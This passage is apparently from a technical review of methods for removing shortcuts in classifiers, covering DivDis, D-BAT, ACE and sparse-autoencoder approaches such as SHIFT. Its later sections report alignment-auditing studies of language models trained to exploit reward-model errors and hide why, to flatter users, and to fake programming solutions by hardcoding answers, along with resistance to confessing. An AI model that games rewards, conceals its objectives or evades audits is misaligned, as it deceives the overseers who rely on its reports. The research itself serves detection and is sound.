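$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(f_i)$ is head $i$'s ordinary loss on the source data. The last term deals with a loophole. A head that answers "cow" for every target image also has zero mutual information with the other head, so this term penalises heads whose overall proportions of answers differ from an expected mix $p(y)$, such as the mix in the source data.

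Early in training, both heads will probably learn to rely on grass, the easier feature, and so give nearly the same answers on the target data. To reduce the penalty, one head has to change some of those answers while still classifying the source data correctly, which it can do by relying on the animal instead. Its answer for a camel on grass then changes from "cow" to "camel", while the other head's stays "cow". Lee and colleagues observed this sequence in a simplified task with points on a plane, where either coordinate was enough to classify the source data. For about the first 100 training steps, the heads drew similar boundaries and the mutual information rose. After that it fell, and each head began to rely on a different coordinate.

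For a harder test, they removed the exceptions from Waterbirds and MultiNLI and used the original validation images or sentences, without labels, as target data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, no exceptions | MultiNLI, no exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Standard training | 7.0% | 22.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 39.8% |
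| Ordinary ensemble of two | 34.8% | not tested |
| Better member of an ordinary ensemble | 36.0% | not tested |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 71.5% |

The ensemble figures come from a separate comparison, so the gap between 7.0% and 34.8% may not be due to the second network. Group DRO does badly because each bird class now contains only one group, so the method can only rebalance the classes. Using labels to pick the better member of an ordinary ensemble added only about one percentage point, presumably because neither network had learned to rely on the bird.

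Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on the chest X-rays with drains. For patients without a drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.737. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The gain is small, and the test doesn't quite represent an unknown shortcut, because the researchers had to know about the drains to sample the unlabelled images so that half showed one.

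### D-BAT and opposite answers

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time (*Agree to Disagree*, 2022). It trains a second model to approximate the rule that disagrees most with the first model on the target data while still fitting the source data. The intended rule also fits the source data, so the first model's error on the target data can't be larger than its disagreement with this worst-case rule. This bound holds even though nobody knows the intended rule's answers on the target data.

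The first model, $h_1$, comes from standard training. D-BAT then freezes it and trains $h_2$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_S(h_2) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\Big[-\ln\big(p_1(x)\,(1-p_2(x)) + (1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the loss on the source data, $T$ is the target data, and $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to "cow". The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the models disagree if each picks an answer at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose the first model gives a camel on grass a 95% probability of being a cow. If the second gives it 90%, the penalty is 1.97, and if the second gives it 10%, the penalty is 0.15. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both models together but found this unstable.

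D-BAT provably works in a simple case with two features, colour and shape, that both match the label perfectly in the source data. If the first model uses only colour and the target data include the combinations of colour and shape missing from the source data, the best second model uses only shape.

The next table gives accuracy for the better of the two models. In the first three datasets, which pair or colour digits, the shortcut has no exceptions. The last column gives accuracy when the target data came from a different source than the test data.

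| Dataset | Standard training | D-BAT, target data like the test data | D-BAT, other target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours in tissue images | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Waterbirds (average accuracy) | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

For the last column, the researchers used only half of the coloured digits, and standard training scored 27.1%. In the vehicle test, the other target data joined digits to pictures of frogs, cats and the like, with no cars or trucks. D-BAT still did somewhat better than chance.

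The tumour images are the most realistic case, because nobody planted a shortcut in them. The model has to work on images from a hospital missing from the source data. DivDis scored 90.4% on the same dataset, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in different visual styles, D-BAT made almost no difference to a single model.

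### ACE and selective disagreement

DivDis and D-BAT apply their penalties to all the target data, including photographs of cows on grass, where the two rules should agree. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) penalise agreement only on the images where the heads are already closest to disagreeing.

1. Choose a lower bound on the share of target images where the two rules differ, such as 10%.
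2. For each target image, calculate the probability that head 1 answers "cow" and head 2 "camel", and the probability of the reverse.
3. Take the $k$ images with the highest probability of the first combination, set $A$, and the $k$ with the highest probability of the second, set $B$. With 100 images and a bound of 10%, $k$ is 5.
4. Train the heads on these images as if those answers were correct labels, and on the source data as usual.
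5. Repeat with each new batch of images.

The loss on the target data is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in A}\big[\ell_1(\text{cow}) + \ell_2(\text{camel})\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in B}\big[\ell_1(\text{camel}) + \ell_2(\text{cow})\big]$$

where $\ell_1(\text{cow})$ is head 1's loss on image $x$ if the label is "cow", and so on.

Suppose both heads start out relying mainly on grass. For one image of a camel on grass, head 1 gives "cow" a probability of 95%, while head 2 gives it 80%, leaving 20% for "camel". Multiplying head 1's probability for "cow" by head 2's for "camel" gives 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. If that is among the five highest values, ACE trains head 1 towards "cow" and head 2 towards "camel" on this image. Head 2 can most easily make this change by relying more on the animal, which also changes its answers on other images of camels on grass, and some of those enter the next selection.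 In this way, a small accidental difference between the heads can grow into two separate rules.

ACE trains on definite labels, which pushes each head to be confident. Daniels and colleagues argue that this moves the boundary between classes away from dense clusters of images, making a head less likely to learn a blend of animal and background. DivDis doesn't push its heads to be confident. ACE starts with a bound of zero and raises it gradually, which matters most when the final bound is too high.

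### Mix rate

The *mix rate* is the share of target data on which the candidate rules give different answers. For two rules,

$$r = \Pr_{x \sim T}\big[f_{\text{animal}}(x) \neq f_{\text{background}}(x)\big]$$

Each of the three losses suits a different mix rate. The table shows this for a case where one head has learned exactly the animal rule and the other exactly the background rule, so a suitable loss should have nothing left to correct. It assumes that cows and camels are equally common, as are grass and sand. For DivDis, the table gives the remaining mutual information. For D-BAT and ACE, it gives the share of target images on which the rules rightly agree but the loss still pushes the heads apart.

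| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 10% | ACE, bound 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 90% | 0 | 40% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Daniels and colleagues prove in general when the correct pair of heads has the lowest possible loss. Under DivDis, it does only if the rules are statistically independent, and under D-BAT, only if they always disagree. Under ACE, it does whenever the mix rate for each combination of answers is at least as high as its bound. Independence means a mix rate of 50% only when the classes are balanced. If 80% of the target images show cows and 80% show grass, independent rules have a mix rate of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%.

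The right heads must achieve the lowest possible loss, but that is not enough. Standard training also meets this requirement, because both rules fit the source data perfectly, yet nothing in it favours learning the second rule.

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods at the five mix rates in the table, on six datasets without exceptions. Three were simple artificial sets, and the others were versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They measured how closely the two heads matched the two rules and compared the results with standard training. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both got worse as the rate moved away from those values. ACE with a bound of 10% beat every other method at a mix rate of 10%. With a bound of 50%, it was best at mix rates of 50% and above but poor below that.

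ACE with a bound of 10% also got worse as the mix rate rose, even though the proof covers all those cases. A bound far below the true rate gives the heads few images on which to disagree, so in practice the bound has to be reasonably close to it. This weakens ACE's main advantage, that it needs only a lower bound. The comparison comes from ACE's developers, who call the method "patent pending" and received part of their funding from the company Aligned AI. They also tested ACE on a benchmark for detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements used to check it.

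### Results on Waterbirds with its exceptions

The developers also ran ACE on ordinary Waterbirds. The table shows average accuracy at naming the bird, the other head's accuracy at naming the background, and worst-group accuracy at naming the bird.

| Method | Bird | Background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |
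| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| ACE, bound 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

The difference in worst-group accuracy between ACE and DivDis is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs. ACE has a clearer advantage in identifying the background, which would help a developer find out what the shortcut is. D-BAT's average of 60.2% is far below the 88.7% that Pagliardini and colleagues reported, so differences in setup may explain much of its poor result. When Daniels and colleagues trained the second head on background labels instead of bird labels, D-BAT's average for the bird rose to 89.6%.

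These worst-group figures are all well below the 88.1% that XRM reached by inferring groups. When the data do contain exceptions, there seems to be little reason to prefer a disagreement method.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Lee and colleagues found that DivDis is easier to tune than the methods that learn from a first model's mistakes. On ordinary Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% when they tuned for the worst group and 81.0% when they tuned for average accuracy on the target data. Just Train Twice lost about 24 points when they made the same switch. On CelebA, DivDis got 55.0% either way. They also found that accuracy on held-out source data was a good guide to the best settings, so developers might not need target labels.

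Daniels and colleagues doubt that this works when the source data contain no exceptions, because a model can then get perfect source accuracy from the shortcut alone. In their tests, loss on held-out source data did not correlate with DivDis's performance. They instead use the combined loss on held-out source and unlabelled target data. This loss correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy for ACE, but for the other two methods it was a good guide only when the mix rate suited them.

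The same loss can help set ACE's bound. In theory, it stays roughly constant until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rises, so a developer can try many bounds and keep the highest one before the loss gets much worse. This gave a very strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on real photographs. But the researchers chose their cut-off, the best fifth of the losses, using the true mix rates and test results, and nobody has shown that it works on new data.

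### Choosing between the heads

Once the heads have learned to predict differently, someone has to identify the one that follows the intended rule. In their main procedure, *active querying*, Lee and colleagues add up the differences between the heads' predictions for each target image, ask a person to label the images with the largest totals, and keep the head that gets the most right. If there are two classes and two heads that disagree on an image, its label matches exactly one head's prediction.

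On the images that join a digit to a vehicle, a single label was enough to choose the better head, compared with about 32 when the images were chosen at random. On Waterbirds and CelebA without exceptions, DivDis with 4 target labels had better worst-group accuracy than two other methods with 128. One added the labelled images to standard training, and the other, deep feature reweighting, retrained a network's last layer.

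This requires much less of the person than group labels do, and they don't have to know that the background matters. The heads' disagreement identifies the revealing images, such as a camel on grass, and the person labels that one "camel". They still have to label these images correctly, which is easy for camels but may be hard in other tasks.

For random queries, Lee and colleagues also give a number of labels that is enough to find the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

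$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. With two heads, a 30-point difference and 95% certainty, this comes to 98 labels. With twenty heads it is 149, so extra heads add fairly little to the cost of labelling. Halving the difference between the best two heads has a much larger effect, since it quadruples the number.

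Choosing between the heads doesn't require labels. On a source image where both heads gave the same answer, Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that influence a prediction, showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. A person who knows that the vehicle is the intended feature can choose the right head from that picture alone. Existing outlines of the objects in the images could automate the choice.

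A developer can also keep all the models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five classes of small photographs, then showed them unfamiliar images. Ordinary ensembles often gave more than 90% probability to one of the five classes, while D-BAT's ensembles mostly gave less than 70%. Both kinds of ensemble were about equally accurate on the familiar classes.

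Another possibility is to average the models' answers. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, using models that keep adjusting to unlabelled images after training. Such models usually adjust to make their own predictions more confident, but more than one solution can do this. In five runs on blurred photographs, the final confidence scores were almost identical, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the model at once, push them to differ, and average their predictions, which raised accuracy by roughly 1 to 4 points in their tests. Averaging makes the result more stable, but if most of the copies use the background, it can't favour the animal as a label could.

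### How much depends on the target data and the network

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give the most thorough criticism of DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They too found that each method has its own best mix rate, and that accuracy can fall by up to 30 points at other rates. In a simple example with points on a plane, when the intended rule and the shortcut always disagree on the target data, D-BAT's second model learns the intended rule, while DivDis's learns a diagonal boundary that mixes the two features. At a mix rate of 50%, DivDis's second model learns the intended rule and D-BAT's learns the exact reverse of the shortcut. Changing the number of heads or the strength of the penalty did not make up for an unsuitable mix rate.

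They also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. Take two target images, a camel on grass and a cow on sand, and three rules:

| Rule | Camel on grass | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cow | Cow |
| 2 | Camel | Camel |
| 3 | Cow | Camel |

Benoit and colleagues show that for a target set of $n$ images there can be $2n-1$ rules where every pair differs on at least half of the images, yet no rule gets more than half right, which is no better than guessing. In practice the methods succeed because networks tend to learn meaningful features, such as animals and backgrounds, rather than arbitrary lists of answers. This tendency produces shortcuts, but it also makes the second rule useful.

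The choice of network matters a great deal. On Waterbirds without exceptions and on Office-Home, the best combination of architecture and pretraining beat the second best by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets. Performance on ImageNet, the usual measure of a network's quality, predicted these results poorly. With its second-best network on Waterbirds, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, even though the researchers assumed that somebody always picks the better head.

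The best network can also depend on the target data. Benoit and colleagues found one rule that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and another that ResNet-18, a standard image network, tends to learn. Both rules always matched the label in the source data, but in the target data one was always wrong and the other was right half the time. The researchers then trained D-BAT with each network.

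| Target data | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network's rule always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18's rule always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT works here when its first model learns the rule that is always wrong on the target data, because the opposite answers are then correct. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't check whether this condition holds.

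### What the heads disagree about

The number of heads is also a guess. Lee and colleagues made images from four small pictures, any of which was enough to determine the label. With two heads, the best accuracies for the four pictures were 97.6%, 63.9%, 61.8% and 51.7%. Four heads raised the middle two to 73.0% and 69.2%, but the hardest picture only reached 52.7%, barely better than chance. Adding heads doesn't reliably help. On Waterbirds, Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using up to five heads, and DivDis got worse with 64.

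Heads can also disagree over something irrelevant. If the target photographs come from a different camera, for example, a head could learn "grass means cow, except in pictures from the new camera". That rule fits the source data and disagrees with the first head without using the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling source from target data is easier than learning a different feature. Daniels and colleagues list a similar weakness for ACE and suggest penalising differences between the network's representations of the two datasets.

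A related difficulty with large, varied datasets is that it is often unclear what target data to use. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, trained ensembles of five models on ImageNet. For D-BAT and DivDis, the target data were artistic pictures of the same kinds of object. On slightly corrupted photographs, the five models gave an average of only 1.04 different answers per image under either method, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble.

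Their own method needs no target data and encourages the models to disagree on difficult training images. On a set of especially hard photographs, averaging the five models gave 43.0% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for an ordinary ensemble, 37.8% for D-BAT and 36.3% for DivDis. But in one version of the method, the models also gave five different answers to almost every ordinary ImageNet photograph, so at most one of the five could have been right each time. If the shortcut and the intended feature are completely correlated in the training data, there is also no reason to expect a difficult training image to separate them.

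The losses may be at fault in some cases. Gradient descent can't maximise a simple count of disagreements, so researchers use smooth substitutes. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that for two common substitutes, a model can reach the lowest possible loss without disagreeing as much as it could. They note that D-BAT's loss, which is different, has no formal guarantee either. Their replacement loss produced more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested. However, they tested it for estimating a model's error on new data, not for removing shortcuts, and more disagreement could make things worse for a developer with a low mix rate.

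Improving the loss cannot help if the two rules agree on every target image. When Benoit and colleagues moved the mix rate towards zero, both DivDis and D-BAT fell to chance. Target photographs from the same farms and deserts as the source data would have this problem. A developer who has never thought about backgrounds has no particular reason to look for a photograph of a camel on grass.

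## Finding a model's features with sparse autoencoders

Almost all the methods so far need examples on which the shortcut and the intended feature disagree, either in the training data or among unlabelled images. A developer who has no such examples can still examine the trained model. A classifier that relies on the background has to represent it somewhere in its activations, and a person who could interpret those activations might notice it.

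Activations are hard to read directly because a single neuron, one number in the list a layer produces, often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers train it without labels, so they don't have to say in advance what it should find.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

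When a language model reads a token (a word or part of a word), each layer produces a list of $d$ numbers, $a$. The autoencoder turns this list into $k$ coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and then uses the coefficients to rebuild the list:

$$c = h(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i f_i$$

Each *feature* $f_i$ is a direction in the space of activations, and its coefficient $c_i$ measures how strongly it is present. The function $h$ typically sets negative values to zero. The dictionary contains more features than the list has numbers, often many times more. Training adjusts the features, the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise a loss over $N$ activations, which Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, write in a general form. The usual version is

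$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \big\| a^{(n)} - \hat{a}^{(n)} \big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i^{(n)} \Big)$$

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises large coefficients and so favours using few features. Suppose three features with coefficients adding up to 4 rebuild an activation with an error of 0.10, while twenty features adding up to 9 achieve 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the totals are 0.18 and 0.23, so the three-feature version has the lower total. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the twenty-feature version does. Many recent autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest coefficients.

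Training produces features with numbers but no names, so researchers find out what a feature represents by looking at the text on which its coefficient is highest. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to Byzantine art, to Constantinople, and to the Eastern Roman Empire in English, French and Spanish. Dictionaries are too large for people to describe every feature, so researchers usually show a language model texts with high and low coefficients and ask what the high ones have in common. They can check the description by having a language model mark other texts for that concept and comparing its marks with the feature's coefficients.

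To switch a feature off, researchers subtract its contribution and let the rest of the model run on the result:

$$a' = a - c_i f_i$$

This leaves the other features in place, along with whatever part of the activation the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

### SHIFT and the biographies of professors and nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to study a classifier that could learn a shortcut. The classifier, a linear one built on the small language model Pythia-70M, was trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

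Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier on the training data, and keep those with a large effect.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data with those features still off.

The effect in the first step is the change in loss when a feature goes to zero. Calculating it exactly would mean running the model once for every feature, so researchers use the gradient to estimate all the effects together:

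$$m(c_i = 0) - m \approx -\,c_i\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial c_i}$$

where $m$ is the loss on the correct label. If a feature has a coefficient of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, switching it off should raise the loss by about 0.6, which means that the classifier was relying on it. Marks, Rager and colleagues used a more accurate version that adds up gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

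This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant. Many of these involved gender, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender instead, so 50% is ideal.

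| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with further training came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data. The further training used the original biographies, in which gender predicts every label, but turning off the gender features left little except the profession to predict from. Having people judge which features to turn off also worked better for the worst-performing group than choosing features by their effect on predicting gender.

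The person who inspects the features doesn't have to name the shortcut beforehand, but does have to recognise it when it appears. This is much less demanding than writing group labels, but it isn't always easy. A feature for "she" and "her" plainly shouldn't be used to classify someone's profession. A feature for caring language would be harder to judge, because it could reflect what nurses do or how people write about women. Recognition was also easier in this experiment because the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew to expect gender.

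Marks, Rager and colleagues chose a complete correlation with alignment in mind. They cite the worry that during training on human feedback, "overseer approval" and "desirable behavior" may predict the reward equally well. Reweighting the data can't help then, but SHIFT in principle still can.

### Blocking features during fine-tuning

SHIFT removes the shortcut after the classifier has learned it. A developer can also hold unwanted features at zero during training. Relying more on those features then can't lower the loss, so training doesn't strengthen the model's dependence on them.

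Casademunt and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and called it *concept ablation fine-tuning*. They applied it to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task produces broadly harmful behaviour, as in the earlier example of the model fine-tuned on insecure code. The method described with that example is closely related, but it edits the training updates instead of the activations.

Blocking features may help simply because it restrains the network, as a penalty on large weights does. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tested this on ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, by blocking either features related to mortality or the same number of features related to artefacts. Blocking the artefact features improved both performance measures, while blocking the mortality features made performance worse. So the benefit depends on choosing the right features, and someone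 who mistakes an intended feature for an artefact can make the model worse.

### A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a fault that nobody had described to them. One group at Anthropic trained a version of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in *reward models*, which are trained on human preferences and produce scores that developers use to train other models. The group first trained it on invented documents about 52 such errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The group then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and for concealing why it did so. The model began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not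 only 47 habits.

Four teams then investigated the model. The table shows how long each took to find out about the invented errors. "Elapsed hours" counts the time when at least one team member was working.

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
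| 3 | Model and training data, no autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after 14 | Over 70 |

Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence stating that the assistant was an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then went through the features active at the end of it. After checking almost 200, the researcher found one that responded to text about biases in reward models. The text that activated it most included some of the invented documents, which made up only 0.01% of the 4.5 million training sequences the teams received.

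The fourfold difference in the table is not a reliable measure of how much autoencoders speed up an audit. The organisers had planned a single team with autoencoders, but when one member solved the problem before most of the others were awake, they split off that person as Team 1. The rest of the group became Team 2 and took longer than Team 3, which had no autoencoders. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answers itself, using the opening of a supposedly private note about what not to mention. The model's continuations mentioned reward models, and a keyword search for that phrase finds the documents.

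Marks, Treutlein and colleagues later found that an ordinary search could have replaced Team 1's method too. They gave the same sentence to a small open-source model that compares texts by meaning, and the 20th closest training document was one of the invented ones. Because this search doesn't use the audited model, Team 1's success doesn't show that the autoencoder exposed something hidden inside the model.

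Autoencoders did have an advantage when the investigator started from an example of the strange behaviour. When asked what wedding rings are made of, the model mentioned gold and added its atomic number, a habit that reward models supposedly favour. In that exchange, a feature for reward-model biases ranked 18th out of a million. Searching for documents similar to such examples usually failed.

The researchers acknowledge that the game was easier because the training data contained the key information explicitly. If a chatbot learned to sound confident because its raters liked confidence, there might be no document describing this. Investigators would have to work out the shortcut from features that respond to confident text.

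### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than a person, and it had ten guesses at the behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

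Ordinary conversation alone succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target. Taken together, tools that use a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on targets with the strongest training against confessing.

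The autoencoders did help in individual cases. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one such model, the investigator found the behaviour once in 16 attempts without autoencoders and eight times with them. Features for AI governance had led it to ask about policy. Two of the conversational tools succeeded 15 times on the same model.

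In another case, the target model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code and missed the fault. The feature was relevant but not obviously a sign of a fault, so the investigator would have had to guess why it mattered. People or stronger models might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was small even for its time. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that they implanted each behaviour directly, which may make it easier to find than one that emerges from varied training.

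### Features that change from one run to the next

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) says that one of the two main challenges for audits is knowing whether they caught everything. For sparse autoencoders, this depends partly on whether the dictionary of learned features is complete. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Even when they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller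 model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Some of these unshared features were meaningful. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A developer looking for a shortcut the model uses could therefore find it with one dictionary and miss it with another.

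*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of other training runs, and most features came back either almost always or almost never. Switching off stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in each run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same information in different ways.

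The unstable features were mostly rare surface patterns, such as punctuation and word fragments. These make little difference to predicting general text, but a shortcut can be this kind of pattern, so their instability is more worrying for someone looking for shortcuts. The watermark on the ImageNet cartons, for example, is a rare surface pattern that matters a great deal to classifying cartons.

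Gadgil and colleagues combine several autoencoders so that one may find a feature that another misses. In one version, each new autoencoder trains on the part of the activations that the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. The combined autoencoders reconstructed activations better than a single autoencoder with the same number of features, and could also improve the removal of spurious correlations. Combining autoencoders still doesn't guarantee finding every feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues reported that their autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variation in activations unexplained, and a person who inspects only the features won't see a shortcut in that remainder.

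### When a feature mixes two things

The penalty on coefficients can produce misleading features. Suppose an autoencoder is trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, and the activations for each nurse's biography contain a "nurse" direction and a "female" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. Two separate features would have coefficients adding up to 2. A single "female nurse" feature pointing midway between them would reconstruct the activations equally well with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The autoencoder would therefore get a lower loss by merging the two, and switching off the merged feature to remove gender would also remove the profession.

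To separate nursing from gender, the autoencoder needs text in which the two don't always vary together. The text needs no labels and doesn't have to consist of biographies, so it is much easier to find than target data for DivDis. But if a shortcut always accompanies the intended feature, even in general text, the autoencoder can't separate them.

A milder form of this is *feature absorption*. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, give the example of a feature for words starting with S that comes to cover only the short ones. If a gender feature narrowed in a similar way, switching it off would leave some gender information in place. The researchers try to prevent absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens with dots during training, which breaks up patterns that usually occur together. On Pythia-160M with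 160 active features per token, this raised the score on a benchmark for removing spurious correlations from 8.4 to 20.2, but with 40 active features the score fell from 25.8 to 25.0.

That benchmark automates SHIFT but leaves out the step that matters most for an unknown shortcut, which is a person judging the features. It instead selects features using labels for the shortcut itself, much as Marks, Rager and colleagues did in the comparison that used gender labels. A high score shows that the dictionary has features that can be used to remove a known shortcut, but a person reading through the dictionary might have overlooked them.

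### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They review the studies that made many researchers sceptical, after which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders a lower priority. In one study of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used an autoencoder's coefficients did no better than those that used the original activations. Peng and colleagues explain that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it was built from. Another study found that prompting or fine-tuning a model worked better than turning up a feature for making it write about a chosen concept. In all these tasks, the researchers knew the concept from the start.

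Features have helped researchers discover concepts they had not named in advance. In one study, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on the headlines' representations, picked out the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model to propose them directly. In another study, researchers looked at how a model writes rhyming couplets. They found that a feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model wrote a second line ending in that word.

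Errors do less harm in this kind of work. Once somebody has a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests get more clicks", people can test it without using the autoencoder again, by marking the headlines about protests and counting the clicks. This check rules out false leads, but if the dictionary never contained a concept, there is no hypothesis about it to check.

SHIFT uses the same features to find an unwanted concept and to remove it, so it can suffer both from gaps in the autoencoder's dictionary and from autoencoders' weaknesses in acting on known concepts. A developer could use the autoencoder only to discover that gender matters, and then correct the classifier by other means. Group DRO wouldn't work on the original biographies, because they contain no exceptions, such as male nurses. But a developer who knows that gender is the problem can find biographies of male nurses to add.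 Researchers have also begun to use autoencoders to look for unintended preferences in reward models.

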